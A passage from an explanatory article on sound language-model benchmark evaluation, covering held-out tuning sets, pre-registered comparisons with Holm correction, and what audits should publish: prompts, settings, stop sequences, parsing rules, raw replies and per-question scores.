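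Setting questions aside for tuning leaves fewer for the final run, which weakens the evidence. If the invented benchmark had no spare questions and the evaluator kept only 250 for the final run, the same rates of change would give about 18 gains and 6 losses. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be 0.02 instead of 4 in a million. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, so an evaluator with few questions could tune on a smaller share of them.

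Another protection is to write down the comparisons in advance. *Calculation and rejection diverge* fixed 28 comparisons before its main run, in a plan and an amendment dated a day apart, and labelled later ones exploratory. It also used the Holm adjustment, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. With 28 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. *FutureBench* (2026) instead names one comparison as its main test and calls the rest exploratory. The invented audit planned two tests, one for the prompt and one for the training, and its result for the prompt easily meets the stricter standard.

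Correcting only the score of the model that did worse than expected will usually raise that score while leaving the errors in the other models' scores. Berriche and colleagues applied the same corrections to all ten of their models, and nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On SecEval, Gemma 4 31B rose from 9.5% to 78.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.0% to 71.8%.

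### What to publish

Consistent practices for evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance that the US standards institute NIST released in January 2026. The faults in existing benchmarks show what a report needs to contain.

The audit should give the exact prompt, including any general instructions, solved examples and the chat template. Huang and colleagues print both the misleading prompt given to Mistral Large and its replacement, so readers can see which sentence changed. The settings matter as much as the prompt. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings on each of eight benchmarks. Of those 72 settings, the documentation omitted 36 and conflicted with the released code on eight more.

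None of the eight documented its stop sequence, the text that makes the software end a reply. RedSage-Bench used a line break. Qwen3.6 35B wrote one during its reasoning, which ended the reply before it reached an answer, and it scored 0.0%. Without that stop sequence, and with enough tokens to finish, it scored 85.9%.

The report should also state how the software finds the answer in a reply, what counts as correct and what happens to replies it can't read. If another model does the grading, the report should give that model's name, version and instructions. It should also put the share of unreadable replies beside the accuracy, as in "52.0% correct, with 14.0% unreadable and counted as wrong" for the invented model. Huang and colleagues treat an unusual share of unreadable replies for one model in one subject as a warning about the test rather than a finding about the model.

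Publishing the raw replies lets others apply a new scoring rule without running the model again, which may be impossible once a company has changed or withdrawn it. The scores for each question should also be published, because McNemar's test can't be calculated from two totals. Babarytskyi and colleagues released the scores of 19 models on each of their 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, so anyone can recompute the results without a graphics processor.

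Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the details of the test on a standard card, with one version for people and one for software. They want a card for each task because tasks within a benchmark can have different prompts and scoring rules. The model's version and the date of the run belong in a separate record, since they change while the test stays the same.

Finally, the report should give results under more than one format and explain what each one measures. The invented model scored 59.8% when people marked its JSON replies, 64.3% when it reasoned freely with options and 56.0% when it answered without options. Reordering the options can also be informative. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked models which of two sentences was correct Ukrainian, then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the 19 models gave the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, so they were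 choosing by position. One model had the third-highest accuracy on these questions but picked the same sentence both times on fewer than one pair in five.
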